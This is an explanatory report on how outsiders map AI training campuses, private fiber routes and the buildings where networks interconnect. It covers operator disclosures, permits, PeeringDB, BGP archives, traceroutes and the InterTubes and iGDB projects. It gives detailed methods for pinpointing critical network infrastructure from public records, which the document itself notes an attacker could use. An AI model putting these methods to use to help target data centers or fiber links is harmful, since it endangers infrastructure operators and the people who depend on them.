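# Mapping data centers, private fiber routes and network interconnection from public sources

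## What an outside map of AI training would have to show

Companies train the largest AI models in data centers full of specialized chips, and the biggest of these sites can draw as much electricity as a mid-sized city. Outsiders use public sources to try to find these sites and work out how their owners connect them: building permits, utility filings, satellite images, fiber maps published by carriers, databases in which networks list their locations, and archives of internet routing data. The research organization Epoch AI studies the buildings, and its public database covered 96 AI data centers in late November 2026. Since the early 2000s, academic researchers have studied the fiber and the places where networks meet. Buildings have become easier to find and measure, but most of the private links between them are no longer publicly visible.

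The links between data centers matter even to people who cannot read the traffic on them. Microsoft encrypts customer traffic on the links between its data centers, which hides the content but not the cables or where they end. A map of those endpoints helps security planners, researchers and neighbors of a proposed site, but an attacker can use it too.

### From the chip to the edge of the network

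Training a large model is one job that runs on many chips at once. Each chip processes part of the data and shares its results with all the others, and then they all update the model together. Microsoft's Mark Russinovich explains in the company's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* that a slow connection anywhere leaves the rest of the chips idle.

Microsoft's *Infinite scale* describes a design in which each rack holds up to 72 Nvidia GPUs (the processors most used for AI), linked by very fast short-range connections. An Ethernet network connects GPUs across racks at 800 gigabits per second, so that hundreds of thousands of them can work as one computer. Microsoft gave the buildings two stories to keep the cables short. A frontier training campus consists of one or more neighboring buildings of this kind, with enough AI chips to train the largest models. An outside observer can see the buildings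 but not the network inside them.

Some companies also connect one campus to another. Microsoft says a dedicated network directly connects its AI sites in Atlanta and Wisconsin, which GeekWire puts roughly 700 miles apart. Such a link is part of a private backbone, a long-distance network that a company runs to carry its own traffic between its sites. Traffic between Microsoft's data centers stays on its backbone and never crosses the public internet.

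A company's network has to connect to other companies' networks somewhere. Microsoft divides its cloud network into four parts: the network inside a data center, a regional gateway that gathers traffic from all the data centers in a region, the wide area network between regions, and an edge network where its equipment connects to other companies' equipment. The edge connects to more than 4,000 other networks in more than 175 locations. These locations can be far from any training campus, and they are much better documented because the operators of other networks need to know where to connect.

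### How networks meet

The internet is a collection of separately run networks. Engineers count them by autonomous system, or AS. *Guidelines for creation, selection, and registration of an Autonomous System (AS)* (Hawkinson and Bates, 1996) defines an AS as a connected group of address blocks under a single, clearly defined routing policy. Each AS has a number, and public registers show who holds it.

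Networks learn how to reach one another through the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP). Suppose network X holds a block of addresses that customers of its neighbor Y want to reach. Traffic flows from Y to X only after X announces the block to Y and Y accepts the announcement. Traffic in the other direction needs a separate announcement and acceptance. Public archives such as Route Views collect these announcements from many networks and so record which networks offer to carry traffic to which addresses.

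Two networks peer when they exchange traffic over a direct connection. They usually peer in a colocation facility, a building where many networks rent space for their equipment. They can both connect to an internet exchange point (IXP), shared switching equipment through which many networks peer. According to *Detecting Network Disruptions At Colocation Facilities* (2019), IXPs range from one switch with a few members to systems that span continents. Two networks can also peer privately, typically over a cross-connect, a cable that runs directly from one network's equipment to the other's.

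Much of what outsiders know about these arrangements comes from PeeringDB, a free public database that the networks maintain (PeeringDB's *Glossary* calls it the first stop in making interconnection decisions). According to PeeringDB's *Data Ownership Policy Document* (2020), an entry for a connection to an exchange includes the port's speed and internet addresses, but an entry for private peering gives only the building where the network is present, without the partner or the capacity. PeeringDB also defines a facility as a public, centralized location that houses tenants' equipment, so a campus that one company fills with its own chips does not fit the definition.

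### Fiber in the ground

Over land, all of this traffic runs through glass fibers, and most long-distance fibers run through conduit, the buried pipe that protects the cables. *The Revenge of Distance*, a study of infrastructure vulnerability, pointed out that fiber usually follows existing roads, railroads, pipelines or sewers. New conduit is expensive, so carriers often pull their cables through conduit that is already there. *InterTubes* (Durairajan, Barford and colleagues, 2015) found a great deal of such sharing in the United States.

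A company that wants a private link between two cities can lay its own cable, either in a new trench or in rented conduit space. It can also lease dark fiber, which is installed strands without transmission equipment, and attach its own equipment at the ends. Or it can buy a wavelength, which is one channel of light on a strand that a carrier operates and shares among customers. Lumen Technologies' *Form 10-K* (2026), the annual report of a large American carrier, lists conduit, dark fiber and wavelength services.

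How a company obtains a link affects how much an outsider can find. A new trench generally needs permits, which leave records. A lease of strands in an existing cable may leave no trace outside the contract, and a wavelength changes nothing in the ground. Leases are also long. Zayo Group's *Form 10-K* (2017) gives 20 years as the typical term of an indefeasible right of use, the industry's standard contract for exclusive use of a strand. A link that a company starts using today may therefore run on fiber it obtained long ago. Microsoft says this is true of part of its AI network, which it assembled from new cable and cable it had acquired years earlier.

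Route miles and fiber miles are often confused. A route mile is a mile of path on the ground, and a fiber mile is a mile of one strand. In Zayo Group's example, a ten-mile segment with a 144-strand cable counts as 10 route miles and 1,440 fiber miles. Zayo's whole network in 2017 had 123,841 route miles and about 10.4 million fiber miles, an average of 84 strands per route. Microsoft reports more than 120,000 new "fiber miles" in one of its accounts of the AI network, and "120,000 miles of dedicated fiber" in the other. If these are route miles, the total would nearly equal Zayo's 2017 network. If they are fiber miles, they would cover about 1,400 miles of path at Zayo's average, and more if Microsoft holds only a few strands on each route.

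### Why a physical map and a routing map differ

A hypothetical company has two campuses. It leases dark fiber between them, in a conduit that two carriers also use, and it peers with both carriers at a colocation facility in a third city.

A physical map would show the campuses, the conduit and the colocation building. A map made from BGP data would show only the company's AS next to the two carriers' ASes. The link between the campuses would be missing, because both ends lie in the same AS and BGP archives record what networks announce to each other. Hawkinson and Bates note that an AS appears to its neighbors to have one coherent interior routing plan, whatever its operator does inside. The conduit would be missing too, because BGP tables show "logical domain adjacencies rather than physical connectivity" (*Accuracy and Scaling Phenomena in Internet Mapping*).

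The routing map can also mislead, because it shows the two carriers as independent alternatives even though one excavator could cut both. Sahoo and Acharya (2026), in *Disjoint in Name Only*, call this "illusory resilience" and define an index for it. For two paths that share no AS and no IP link, the index is the hazard-weighted total of the physical resources (conduits, buildings, power supplies) that both paths use, divided by the hazard-weighted total of those that either path uses. It ranges from zero, when the paths share nothing physical, to one, when they share everything. An outsider normally cannot compute the index, because only the carriers have the complete list of resources. Sahoo and Acharya treat it as a real quantity for which public data can provide only indirect evidence.

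Tools that probe the network directly reveal somewhat more. Traceroute lists the routers that answer along a path, and researchers can try to work out which buildings those routers are in. They still have to infer the cable between the routers, and they can only trace paths they can send traffic over.

### Six questions

A complete outside map of AI training would answer six questions. They run roughly from the easiest to the hardest.

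1. Does a site exist, and where is it? Large sites are hard to hide because their cooling equipment has to stand outdoors, where satellites can photograph it, as Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* explains. Drawing the boundary of a site takes some judgment. Epoch AI groups buildings that share a hardware owner or operator and stand, as a rule of thumb, less than 10 kilometers apart, and it notes that the buildings "may or may not be networked together."

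2. How large is it? The usual measures are IT power, the electricity that the computing equipment can draw without cooling and other overheads, and H100-equivalents, which express computing capacity as a number of Nvidia H100 chips. They can rank sites differently. The largest site in Epoch AI's database by IT power is only third by computing capacity.

3. Who uses it? One company may own the building, another the chips, and a third may train its models there. Epoch AI acknowledges that after construction outsiders often do not know for sure who is using the computers.

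4. Which sites are joined? The question concerns private links, since every site can reach the public internet somehow. For some campuses the right answer may be "none." Before the first gigawatt-scale sites had opened, Epoch AI guessed that training at a single site would remain the norm for another two years, because individual sites were growing fast enough. It added that this was far from clear.

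5. Along which route? An answer would name the conduits, and would establish whether a backup link really takes a different path.

6. With what capacity? This is the number of strands, times the wavelengths on each strand, times the data rate of each wavelength. With the equipment in Zayo Group's 2017 glossary, 40 wavelengths at 100 gigabits per second, one strand carries 4 terabits per second. Five GPUs at 800 gigabits each would fill it. Newer equipment carries more, but whoever leases dark fiber chooses the equipment, so a strand count alone does not settle the matter.

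### Four grades of evidence

Answers to these questions also differ in how well anyone knows them, and it helps to sort them into four grades.

Some facts come from the operators themselves, such as Microsoft's account of its Atlanta and Wisconsin sites and nearly everything that networks enter about themselves in PeeringDB. Operators are best placed to know these facts, but they also decide what to leave out and how to word the rest, as the two versions of the 120,000-mile figure show.

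Other facts appear in public documents, such as permits, utility filings and right-of-way agreements. These are a useful check on publicity because people write them for other purposes, and errors in them usually have legal consequences. But they often record plans, so a permit for four buildings does not prove that all four were built.

Facts inferred with known error come from indirect signs, using a method that has been tested on cases with known answers. Sahoo and Acharya tested one such method on undersea cables. They marked two cable systems on the same intercontinental route as exposed to a shared hazard if both came ashore within a common 25-kilometer zone. The rule identified ten of eleven pairs that incidents in 2024 had damaged together. But between 31% and 100% of all pairs on the routes they studied satisfy the rule, so this result is less impressive than it sounds. Readers can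 use these figures to judge how far to rely on the rule.

The rest is guessed, and a guess can look just like an inference until somebody tests it. Sahoo and Acharya also tried a rule on routing data. If two groups of networks both withdrew unusually many routes within the same minute of a known physical incident, the rule counted this as a sign of a shared physical failure. On archived data from five incidents in 2024, the rule fired for none of the twelve pairs they were watching. But when they shifted one group's record in time, so that any match had to be a coincidence, matches turned up in 44.4% of trials, and they dropped the rule.

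A conclusion that rests on several steps is no more certain than the least certain step. If a permit proves that two campuses exist and someone draws a line between them along the nearest highway, the route is still a guess. Such a guess can properly serve as a starting point. Where a carrier's map gave only the endpoints of a link, Durairajan and colleagues tentatively placed it along the closest known road or railroad, then searched public records for documents that would confirm or correct the placement.

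## 2001 to 2015 and after: rebuilding fiber routes from public records

In 2001 a fire in Baltimore's Howard Street Tunnel disrupted several carriers' networks at once because their cables ran through the same tunnel. Sahoo and Acharya call it a canonical example of a shared physical failure. Researchers had no reliable national map of cable routes, which they needed to study such dependence before an accident exposed it.

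*The Revenge of Distance* compared a map of the carrier Genuity's fiber network with the IP network that ran over it, treating each logical link as a series of spans, the actual lengths of cable. This method requires a physical map, and Durairajan and colleagues judged earlier attempts at a US map to be of uncertain quality, lacking important details and impossible to reproduce.

Much of the raw material was already on carriers' websites. To build Internet Atlas, Paul Barford, Ramakrishnan Durairajan and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin–Madison searched for maps that operators had published and recorded the sites and cables in a common geographic format. *Internet Atlas maps the physical internet to enhance security* (Smith, 2017) described the result as the first detailed map of the internet's structure worldwide, and *iGDB* (Anderson, Salamatian and colleagues, 2022) put its coverage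 at more than 1,500 networks. Some of the source maps traced the cable along the ground, while others only drew a line between two city names.

### Four steps to a national map

The InterTubes project of 2015 turned part of this collection into a single map of long-haul fiber in the continental United States, leaving out the dense local networks inside cities. Durairajan and colleagues counted a link as long-haul if it spanned at least 30 miles, connected population centers of at least 100,000 people, or was shared by at least two providers. They arrived at these thresholds while refining the map. In the counts below, a link is one carrier's connection between two places, so one conduit can hold many links.

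The first step was to collect maps that showed where cables physically ran. Nine carriers had published such maps: AT&T, Comcast, Cogent, EarthLink, Integra, Level 3, Suddenlink, Verizon and Zayo. The team had to align some of them with coordinates by hand. Some were also years old, but this was less of a problem than it might seem because conduits rarely go out of use. The nine maps gave 267 cities, 1,258 links and 512 conduits. EarthLink and Level 3 supplied 706 of the links, more than half the total.

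In the second step, the team looked for public documents that placed a named carrier at a particular location, to confirm the routes and find out which carriers shared a conduit. They also accepted weaker evidence. If a link followed a known right-of-way (a strip of land on which a company has permission to build), they took this as a form of validation, and they considered links validated if several carriers' links followed the same path.

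**Step 3: add the carriers whose maps lack exact geography.** Eleven more carriers, among them Sprint, CenturyLink, Cox and NTT, had published maps that showed which cities they connected but not the routes between them. The team tentatively placed these links along the closest known road or railroad. The 1,153 links occupied 347 conduits, of which 317 were already on the map and only 30 were new. Heavy conduit sharing would produce this result, but so would assigning links of unknown position to corridors already on the map, which is why the last step matters.

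In the fourth step, the team returned to the public records to check the links it had just placed. Usually only a few possible rights-of-way connect two cities, so ruling out the alternatives was sometimes enough to confirm a link's route.

The searches were simple. For a Sprint link between two large Californian cities, the team searched for the names of the cities, two carriers and "fiber iru" (IRU stands for indefeasible right of use). They found a document on the US Tax Court's website showing that Sprint, AT&T and at least three other carriers shared the route. It also showed that carriers shared several other routes in the western and southern states.

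The finished map covers 20 carriers and has 273 cities, 2,411 links and 542 conduits. Of the conduits, 486 (about 90%) are shared by at least two carriers. The definition of a long-haul link raises this figure slightly, because it includes short links between small towns only if carriers share them. The team released the data through a US Department of Homeland Security portal.

### What each kind of record contributes

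No single archive holds these documents. Right-of-way law and the local body in charge differ from state to state, so a search has to begin by finding out which office would have the file. The table lists the main kinds of record that Durairajan and colleagues used.

| Record | What it contributes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Right-of-way and road-project documents | The corridor, and often the other lines in it | The utilities section of a Florida parkway project places Comcast beside another carrier, an electric utility and a gas company |
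| State transport department records | Which carriers share or lease conduit along state roads | Some state departments build conduit and lease it out |
| Railroad records | Which carriers have cable beside or under the tracks | A website for class-action settlements with landowners names Sprint, Qwest, Level 3 and WilTel |
| Environmental reviews | A check on the position of a route | The team used impact statements in both rounds of checking |
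| Franchise agreements | A sign that a company has lines in a county or city | An agreement between Cox and a Virginia county suggests a Cox link alongside Comcast and Verizon |
| Leases and indefeasible rights of use | Who uses whose fiber, and between which places | A lease shows Cox on Level 3's fiber between two Florida cities |
| Local government papers | Direct evidence at one spot | A city council update in Illinois includes photographs of Comcast's and AT&T's fiber |

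Most of these records are better at showing where the fiber is than at naming everyone who uses it. A road engineer needs to know that a cable is in the way and whom to call about it, but not who leases each strand. Leases do name the user, but they are contracts between companies, and outsiders see one only if it enters a public file, as with the Florida lease, which was on a city's website.

On the same Florida route, the evidence gets weaker with each inference. The lease showed that Cox used Level 3's fiber. The team then found a news article saying that Comcast used 19,000 miles of Level 3 fiber, with a map that highlighted this route among others, and inferred that Comcast was in the conduit too. The inference is reasonable, but it rests on a map in a news story, and Comcast's entry looks the same as Cox's in the finished data.

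A comparison with federal maps of roads and railroads showed that conduits run beside roads more often than beside railroads, and that the match is closer when both are counted. Some long links in the South and West followed no road or railroad, but the team matched several of them to pipelines for natural gas liquids or refined fuel.

Commercial services also sell fiber maps, typically covering five to seven national carriers. Durairajan and colleagues compared some of these maps with InterTubes by eye and found that they agreed. This agreement is limited support for InterTubes, because the sellers do not make clear where their data come from, and the team suspected that they relied on the same evidence. The team also stated that its map was incomplete, even after reviewing hundreds of documents.

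### Checking the map against the speed of light

The carriers have the information that would settle whether such a map is right. Bozkurt, Aqeel and colleagues (2018), in *Dissecting Latency in the Internet's Fiber Infrastructure*, found a partial way around this while studying how fast the internet could be. Light travels through fiber at about 204,000 kilometers per second. A signal that goes out and back through a conduit of length L therefore needs at least

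minimum round-trip time = 2L ÷ 204,000 km/s

which comes to 9.8 milliseconds for 1,000 kilometers. If a carrier's signals make the trip faster than the map allows, the map must be missing something.

The team obtained the conduit lengths from the InterTubes researchers, for a version of the map with 273 endpoints, 540 links and 20 carriers. For 31 of the links, about 6%, the path was unknown, so the researchers had supplied the straight-line distance. *Dissecting Latency in the Internet's Fiber Infrastructure* notes that these links are mostly long east–west ones and make up 33% of the total distance on the map. Since a straight line is the shortest possible path, their true share is higher, and the map has known paths for at most two-thirds of its mileage.

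AT&T publishes round-trip times between cities in its network, and Bozkurt and colleagues compared 259 of them with AT&T's shortest routes on the InterTubes map. Seven of the times were too short for a signal to travel the mapped route and back. In one case the published time was 5 milliseconds, but the shortest AT&T route on the map was 928 kilometers long and would have taken at least 9.1 milliseconds. The map did contain a direct conduit of 323 kilometers between the two cities, but it did not list AT&T as a user. For eight of the 20 carriers, the links on the map did not form one connected network. The map could be missing conduits or some users of the conduits it contains, and the AT&T case shows that the second kind of error does occur.

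The team also compared the InterTubes lengths with Zayo's published route file, which covers 112,854 kilometers of long-haul fiber that Zayo owns or leases. For the median link, the shortest route in Zayo's file was 8% longer than the InterTubes figure. In a few cases it was more than 50% longer, including one link that was 405 kilometers on the InterTubes map and 619 in Zayo's file. For 20% of the links, the InterTubes figure was too high, exceeding the longest route the team found.

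Part of the disagreement comes from treating the connection between two cities as a single route. Between one pair of western cities, the team found three Zayo routes of 841, 921 and 1,019 kilometers, where InterTubes had a single length of 814 kilometers. For about 12% of the links they examined, the shortest and longest routes differed by more than 100 kilometers. Someone who knows only that a company has a link between two cities cannot tell which route it takes.

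Cable is also longer than the conduit that holds it. Builders leave loops of spare fiber for repairs, which add at least 5% to the length according to the guides Bozkurt and colleagues consulted. Some equipment also adds spools of fiber to correct for wavelengths spreading apart over distance. Two American research networks, ESnet and Internet2, supplied cable lengths that apparently came from timing light through the cable. Most of these exceeded the InterTubes conduit lengths, by 18% at the median, which is about the gap one would expect if both figures were right. In four cases the gap was above 50%, which suggests the cable took a different route.

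Timing is much better for refuting a map than for confirming it, because a time that is too short proves that a shorter path exists, while a time that is too long can have many causes. A large content delivery network, a company that keeps copies of websites close to their users, had servers near both ends of 51% of the conduits. Only 11% of the conduits gave a round-trip time within about 25% of the minimum. Some of the traffic had detoured through other cities, and in other cases the team could not explain the delay. Fiber providers also add spare fiber on purpose so that they can charge more for the faster route, as one provider did when it put an extra 440 kilometers into a New York–London link.

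Another fiber provider told Bozkurt and colleagues that published maps contain routes made from Google Maps driving directions, to hide the real ones from competitors. The team knew of no case where this had changed a route's length much. But if the practice is at all common, it undermines one of the checks in InterTubes, because a line copied from driving directions follows a road even if the cable does not.

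### Assuming that fiber follows the road

InterTubes took the nearest road as a first guess at a fiber route, then looked for documents to confirm it. iGDB, the Internet Geographic Database, accepts the nearest road as the route without that search. This let Anderson and colleagues cover the whole world with little effort and join the physical map to routing data. InterTubes had linked the two only by laying traceroutes over its finished map.

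iGDB joins the two layers by place and by AS number. Sources often give the same city different names, so iGDB assigns every point on the Earth's surface to the nearest city in a standard list of 7,342 urban areas. Each building with network equipment takes the name of its assigned city. If PeeringDB lists a network in that building, iGDB can attach the network's AS number to the city. A user can then find where two networks overlap, or look up the cables between the cities along a traceroute.

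The cable data is the weaker part. The team took only the pairs of linked places from Internet Atlas, because the exact paths in that collection are sensitive and cannot be released. They then computed the shortest road route between the two cities in each pair and stored it as the path. The version described in 2022 has 8,323 of these land paths, along with 29,220 physical sites and 102,216 ASes.

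Anderson and colleagues tested the assumption by laying their paths over a redrawn InterTubes map. Most of the InterTubes cables had an iGDB path that followed them to within 25 miles. They compared the maps by eye and gave no error rate, and the two maps are not independent, since InterTubes had placed some links along roads. The comparison supports the claim that long-haul fiber tends to follow the main transport corridors, but it does not show that a particular cable follows a particular highway.

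The assumption fails in several ways. The comparison missed a long cable in the Southeast that, judging from satellite photographs, probably follows a gas pipeline. A microwave network, which sends signals through the air between towers, would not follow roads either. iGDB also draws many paths along corridors where InterTubes had no fiber, and the team could not confirm that any was there.

A shortest-route rule also gives only one path between two cities, so it would reduce the three Zayo routes described above to one. This matters when the map is used to estimate how many separate routes a carrier has. When Anderson and colleagues redrew an older diagram of AT&T's network along roads, many of its straight lines merged into a few corridors. Some of this merging must be real, since mountains and existing rights-of-way limit where cables can go. But the rule would merge the lines whether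 or not the cables share a route, and the team acknowledged that AT&T might have other paths.

The routing data has gaps too. The team looked for each router's city in its hostname, where engineers often put an airport code or a similar hint. They found no hostname for 36% of the addresses in their traceroutes, and 86% of the hostnames they found contained no usable hint. They could therefore locate only about 9% of the addresses from hostnames alone, and had to place others by their short delay to a router whose city they already knew.

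*Nautilus* (2023), which maps internet links to undersea cables, accepts that iGDB's method may work for long-haul cables on land but finds that it does not work well at sea. *Robustness Analysis of Australia's Internet Using a Multilayer Network Model* (2026) still uses the method's underlying assumption that carriers share the same corridors, because it had no data on the exact position of fibers and conduits. Its justification is that building a long-haul route alone is impractical.

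Guo and Su (2025), in *The effect of the network in cutting carbon for geo-shifted workloads*, estimated the emissions from moving computing work between 19 Amazon and 29 Google cloud regions. Traceroutes between Google's own regions showed no routers in between, so the researchers combined traceroute data with a map of physical infrastructure. The map gave them a plausible path for estimating emissions, but it is not evidence that Google uses that path.

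### A common format for fiber data

All these projects make assumptions because carriers publish so little that others can use. According to *Open Fibre Data Standard and the visibility gap in network resilience* (2026), a guest post on the blog of APNIC, the Asia-Pacific internet registry, undersea cables are fairly well documented, while data on land routes are often incomplete, outdated or in incompatible formats. These gaps also cause problems for carriers. When Cyclone Gabrielle struck New Zealand in 2023, several supposedly separate paths turned out to follow the same corridors or share other physical risks.

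The Open Fibre Data Standard, which grew out of efforts to map Africa's fiber, is meant to give such maps a common format. *Open Fibre Data Standard General* (2025), a presentation from the Caribbean Telecommunications Union (CTU), describes an African map compiled over ten years from shareholder reports, World Bank studies, some operators and various informal sources. The map was only about 70% complete, and many of its networks needed updating. The World Bank, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), Mozilla and the Internet Society then joined with three African organizations to develop a shared standard. Mozilla (2023) explained that fiber networks vary so much, from a few strands to hundreds and from buried to overhead, that nobody can map them all without a common way to describe them.

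In the Open Fibre Data Standard, a network consists of nodes joined by spans. A node can be an exchange point, a cable landing or a place where the cable splits, and a span is the physical connection between two nodes. The standard's *Scope and key concepts* also distinguishes the company that owns the ducts and dark fiber from the company that runs the equipment. A sample record in the standard's documentation lists an owner and a different network provider for the same span, shows that the cable lies in buried ducts, and has a yes-or-no field for dark fiber.

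This would be an advance on InterTubes, which had to work out from scattered documents who used a conduit. An AI company that leased dark fiber and ran its own equipment on it would fit the standard's definition of a network provider, so its name could be recorded. But the standard only describes data that somebody has decided to publish. A span must have two endpoints, but its route over the ground is optional. The standard does not cover the services that run over the network.

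Adoption has been slow. heise's *With one language* reported that the standard had reached version 0.3 and was not yet in wide use. In May 2026, APNIC was still encouraging operators to start by reviewing the data they already had. A standard format also doesn't make carriers more willing to share their data. The ITU keeps a world map of fiber on land, but operators often supply their data under nondisclosure agreements, so researchers typically cannot download the map's data.

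### Leased strands and new routes

For tracing links between AI campuses, the most serious gap in InterTubes is its list of users, which covers 20 internet and cable carriers but no cloud or AI companies. The list is incomplete even for ordinary carriers. When Durairajan and colleagues laid 4.9 million traceroutes from early 2014 over their map, they found signs of many users missing from the documents. For one conduit, they had 18 carriers on record, and names in the traceroute data pointed to another 13.

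Traceroutes could fill in those names because the carriers' routers responded to the probes. When a company leases a strand for traffic between its own sites, traceroutes may not reveal it, as Guo and Su found with Google. A fiber map can then show which corridors were available to the company, and sometimes who owns the conduit, but the company's name will usually be missing.

Information about ownership also goes out of date faster than information about conduit locations. The documents behind InterTubes name Qwest, MCI and WilTel, which by 2015 had become parts of CenturyLink, Verizon and Level 3. Level 3 has since become part of CenturyLink. The Australian study had the same problem. It found no map for TPG, the country's second-largest carrier by market share, and grouped it with Vocus, which had bought TPG's fiber in 2025, on the grounds that the two would use the same network in the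 future.

New construction also makes the maps out of date. Durairajan and colleagues noted in 2015 that companies were adding conduit at a steady rate, and their map cannot include anything built since, such as the new fiber that Microsoft reports for its AI network. Repeating the work would also be harder today. By 2022, Anderson and colleagues had found that fewer carriers were publishing the exact maps that InterTubes started from.

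## 2002 to 2015 and after: locating the buildings where networks meet

Carriers have become more reluctant to show where their fiber runs, but many still publish lists of the buildings where other networks can connect to them. Researchers have combined these lists with routing data and traceroutes to work out which building two networks meet in.

Earlier methods could place a router in a city but not in a particular building. In 2002, Neil Spring, Ratul Mahajan and David Wetherall described Rocketfuel, a system that mapped carriers' routers with traceroutes and inferred their cities from the routers' names. But a large city can have dozens of buildings where networks interconnect. *Mapping Peering Interconnections to a Facility* (Giotsas, Smaragdakis and colleagues, 2015) counted 34 metropolitan areas with at least ten such buildings and presented a method for identifying the one where a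 given interconnection takes place.

### What BGP announcements show

A BGP announcement pairs a block of addresses with the chain of ASes that traffic would cross to reach it. Anyone can use an archive of announcements to compile a profile of a network, showing the blocks it announces, the networks next to it, and how both change over time. Cloudflare's *Routing Information from AS400956* is a free profile of this kind for the cloud company OpenMetal.

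CAIDA, an internet research center at the University of California San Diego, also infers the business relationship behind each connection. Besides peers, a network can have providers, which sell it access to the rest of the internet, and customers, which buy that access from it. An April 2024 copy of CAIDA's *AS 33425* page listed four providers and no peers for CoreWeave, a company that rents out GPUs, along with 23 address blocks containing 79,104 addresses. By 2026, IPinfo's *AS33425*, a commercial profile of the same network, listed 95,232 addresses.

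An observer can reasonably conclude that CoreWeave was growing, but not by how much. Address counts are a poor measure of computing capacity, because machines inside a data center can use private addresses that never appear in BGP. CoreWeave may also have had peers that the archive doesn't show. Networks usually pass on a peer's routes only to their own customers, so an archive that receives no routes from those customers will miss the connection.

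BGP has no standard field for location, capacity or cable type, so two networks that meet in London, Paris and Frankfurt can look the same in archived BGP data as two that meet in a single room.

### Why networks publish their locations

PeeringDB identifies the buildings where networks meet. A network's entry gives its AS number, its policy on whom it will peer with, the exchanges where it has ports and the facilities where it has equipment. The network can choose not to disclose other details. In the *Apple Inc* entry, for example, Apple does not disclose its traffic level but describes its traffic as mostly outbound.

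Networks don't have to have a PeeringDB entry, but it is hard to peer without one. Hurricane Electric, a carrier with an open peering policy, nearly always requires an up-to-date entry, and Apple requires its peers to keep theirs accurate. To peer with Netflix, an internet provider must be able to connect at a location they share, according to Netflix's *Peering With Open Connect*. Networks log in to Cloudflare's peering portal with their PeeringDB accounts. PeeringDB's sponsors include Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta.

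These incentives work best for networks that many others want to reach. *Peering Partner Recommendation for ISPs using Machine Learning* (2025) found 30,504 ASes in PeeringDB's data for June 2024. CAIDA listed almost two and a half times as many, but the 24,475 in both sources were the most significant, judged by their rank and by how many networks depend on them. *SPARC* (2026), a study of how power failures spread to the internet, cites an earlier comparison with BGP data, which found that PeeringDB was generally up to date but underrepresented small exchanges.

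The same incentives give a company no reason to list what its peers don't need. *Visualizing The Rise of Hypergiants*, Salamatian's 2025 study of the largest content companies, often called hypergiants, divides their infrastructure into data centers, points of presence (the places where they connect to other networks) and the private networks between them. The companies want their points of presence to be known, and PeeringDB catalogs them, so Salamatian could follow 22 companies from March 2018 onward. By 2025, Cloudflare and Akamai had each reached more than 200 facilities. The data don't show how many servers either company had or how it connected its sites.

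The database requires care even for points of presence. Salamatian saw a jump in Fastly's locations in December 2021, but a contact at the company explained that many of the sites had opened months earlier and staff had been slow to enter them. The first version of the study showed Yahoo in only two facilities since December 2023. A Yahoo engineer objected on the NANOG mailing list for network operators (2025) that the company had been in many more for at least a decade, and assumed that Salamatian had looked up the wrong one of Yahoo's several AS numbers. Salamatian corrected the figures, but the mistake might have gone unnoticed for a less well-known company.

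PeeringDB may also list exchanges that no longer exist, because it has no strict procedure for removing dead entries. Kirci, Mishra and Vanbever (2026), in *Five Blind Men and the Internet*, could find no website for 166 of the 1,065 exchanges it listed as of January 2023. Euro-IX, an association of exchanges, runs a database that avoids part of this problem by collecting records automatically from the exchanges' own management systems. Neither source covers private peering well. Kirci and colleagues asked 20 exchange operators about their published traffic figures and learned that these leave out private connections between members.

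### Constrained facility search

Giotsas and colleagues called their method constrained facility search. Two networks that connect directly inside a building must both be present there, so comparing their lists of facilities should narrow down where they connect.

The team first needed traceroutes that cross from one network into another, and had to work out which AS each address belonged to. It also had to work out which addresses belonged to the same router, since a router has a separate address for each of its connections. For this the team used MIDAR, which probes addresses repeatedly and compares the identification numbers in the replies. If a router numbers all its packets from one counter, the numbers from its addresses rise together. Some routers, including Google's, did not respond to these probes.

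Suppose a city has five buildings with network equipment. Networks A and C and an internet exchange have published these locations:

| | Buildings |
|---|---|
| Network A | 1, 2, 5 |
| Internet exchange | 2, 4, 5 |
| Network C | 1, 2, 3 |

The search for A's router begins by classifying a connection as public or private. In the first traceroute, an address belonging to A is followed by one from the block that the exchange assigns to its members, so A is peering publicly, over the exchange's switches. If the next address had instead belonged to another network, the connection would have been private.

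The team then compares the two lists. A's router should be in a building where both A and the exchange are present:

{1, 2, 5} ∩ {2, 4, 5} = {2, 5}

If this had left one building, the search would be over. If it had left none, A might be connecting to the exchange from somewhere else through a reseller, which is called remote peering, or one of the lists might be incomplete. Delay measurements can help identify remote peering.

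With two buildings left, the team needs another traceroute, and the choice of target matters. A route to a different network through the same exchange would give the same two buildings again. A private connection to a network present in all of A's buildings would not rule anything out either. Network C is a better target because it is in building 2 but not in building 5. The second traceroute crosses directly from A to C, so the connection is private, and the team compares their lists:

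{1, 2, 5} ∩ {1, 2, 3} = {1, 2}

If MIDAR shows that A uses the same router for both connections, that router must be in a building that appears in both results:

{2, 5} ∩ {1, 2} = {2}

A's router is in building 2. Locating it requires both traceroutes and depends on the two connections sharing a router. If A had used two routers, one could be in building 5 and the other in building 1.

The team repeated the comparison with new targets until one building remained or it had completed 100 rounds. Finding the other end of the connection can be harder. A cross-connect usually joins networks in the same building or complex, but an exchange may connect networks in different buildings, and routers typically answer a traceroute only from the address where the probe arrived. When the team could not run a traceroute in the opposite direction, it chose the closest candidate, because exchanges tend to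 keep traffic on nearby switches. In a test at AMS-IX, an exchange in Amsterdam, this rule gave the exact building in 77% of cases.

### How well the search worked

For the full study, Giotsas and colleagues compiled a list of 1,694 facilities, 3,303 networks and 13,206 records placing a network in a facility. They ran traceroutes to five content companies, including Google and Akamai, and five large carriers from 8,517 vantage points in 170 countries. Most of the vantage points were small measurement devices on volunteers' connections, and others were "looking glasses," public web pages where anyone can run a test on a network's router.

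The search matched each of 9,812 router addresses to a single building, or 70.65% of those observed at the edges of the target networks. About 40% had been matched after ten rounds, and there was little progress after round 40. Hostnames alone would have located only 32% of the addresses, and only to the city level.

Giotsas and colleagues had no complete record to check these answers against, so they collected partial ones. Some carriers tag their BGP routes with codes that show where each route entered the network, and the team worked out what 109 of these codes meant. Some networks put the name of the building in their routers' hostnames.

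| Check | Correct building |
|---|---|
| Two content companies that reviewed the results | 474 of 540 (88%) |
| Route tags from four carriers | 170 of 189 (90%) |
| Hostnames from seven operators | 282 of 313 (90%) |
| Public connections listed by five European exchanges | 322 of 325 (99%) |

These checks covered only about a tenth of the results. The exchanges' score is also inflated, because the team had taken complete lists of members and buildings from the same exchanges' websites. The content companies' 88% is probably a better guide to how the method performs with ordinary data. In that check, 95% of the answers named the right city, and facilities missing from the team's list caused 70% of the errors.

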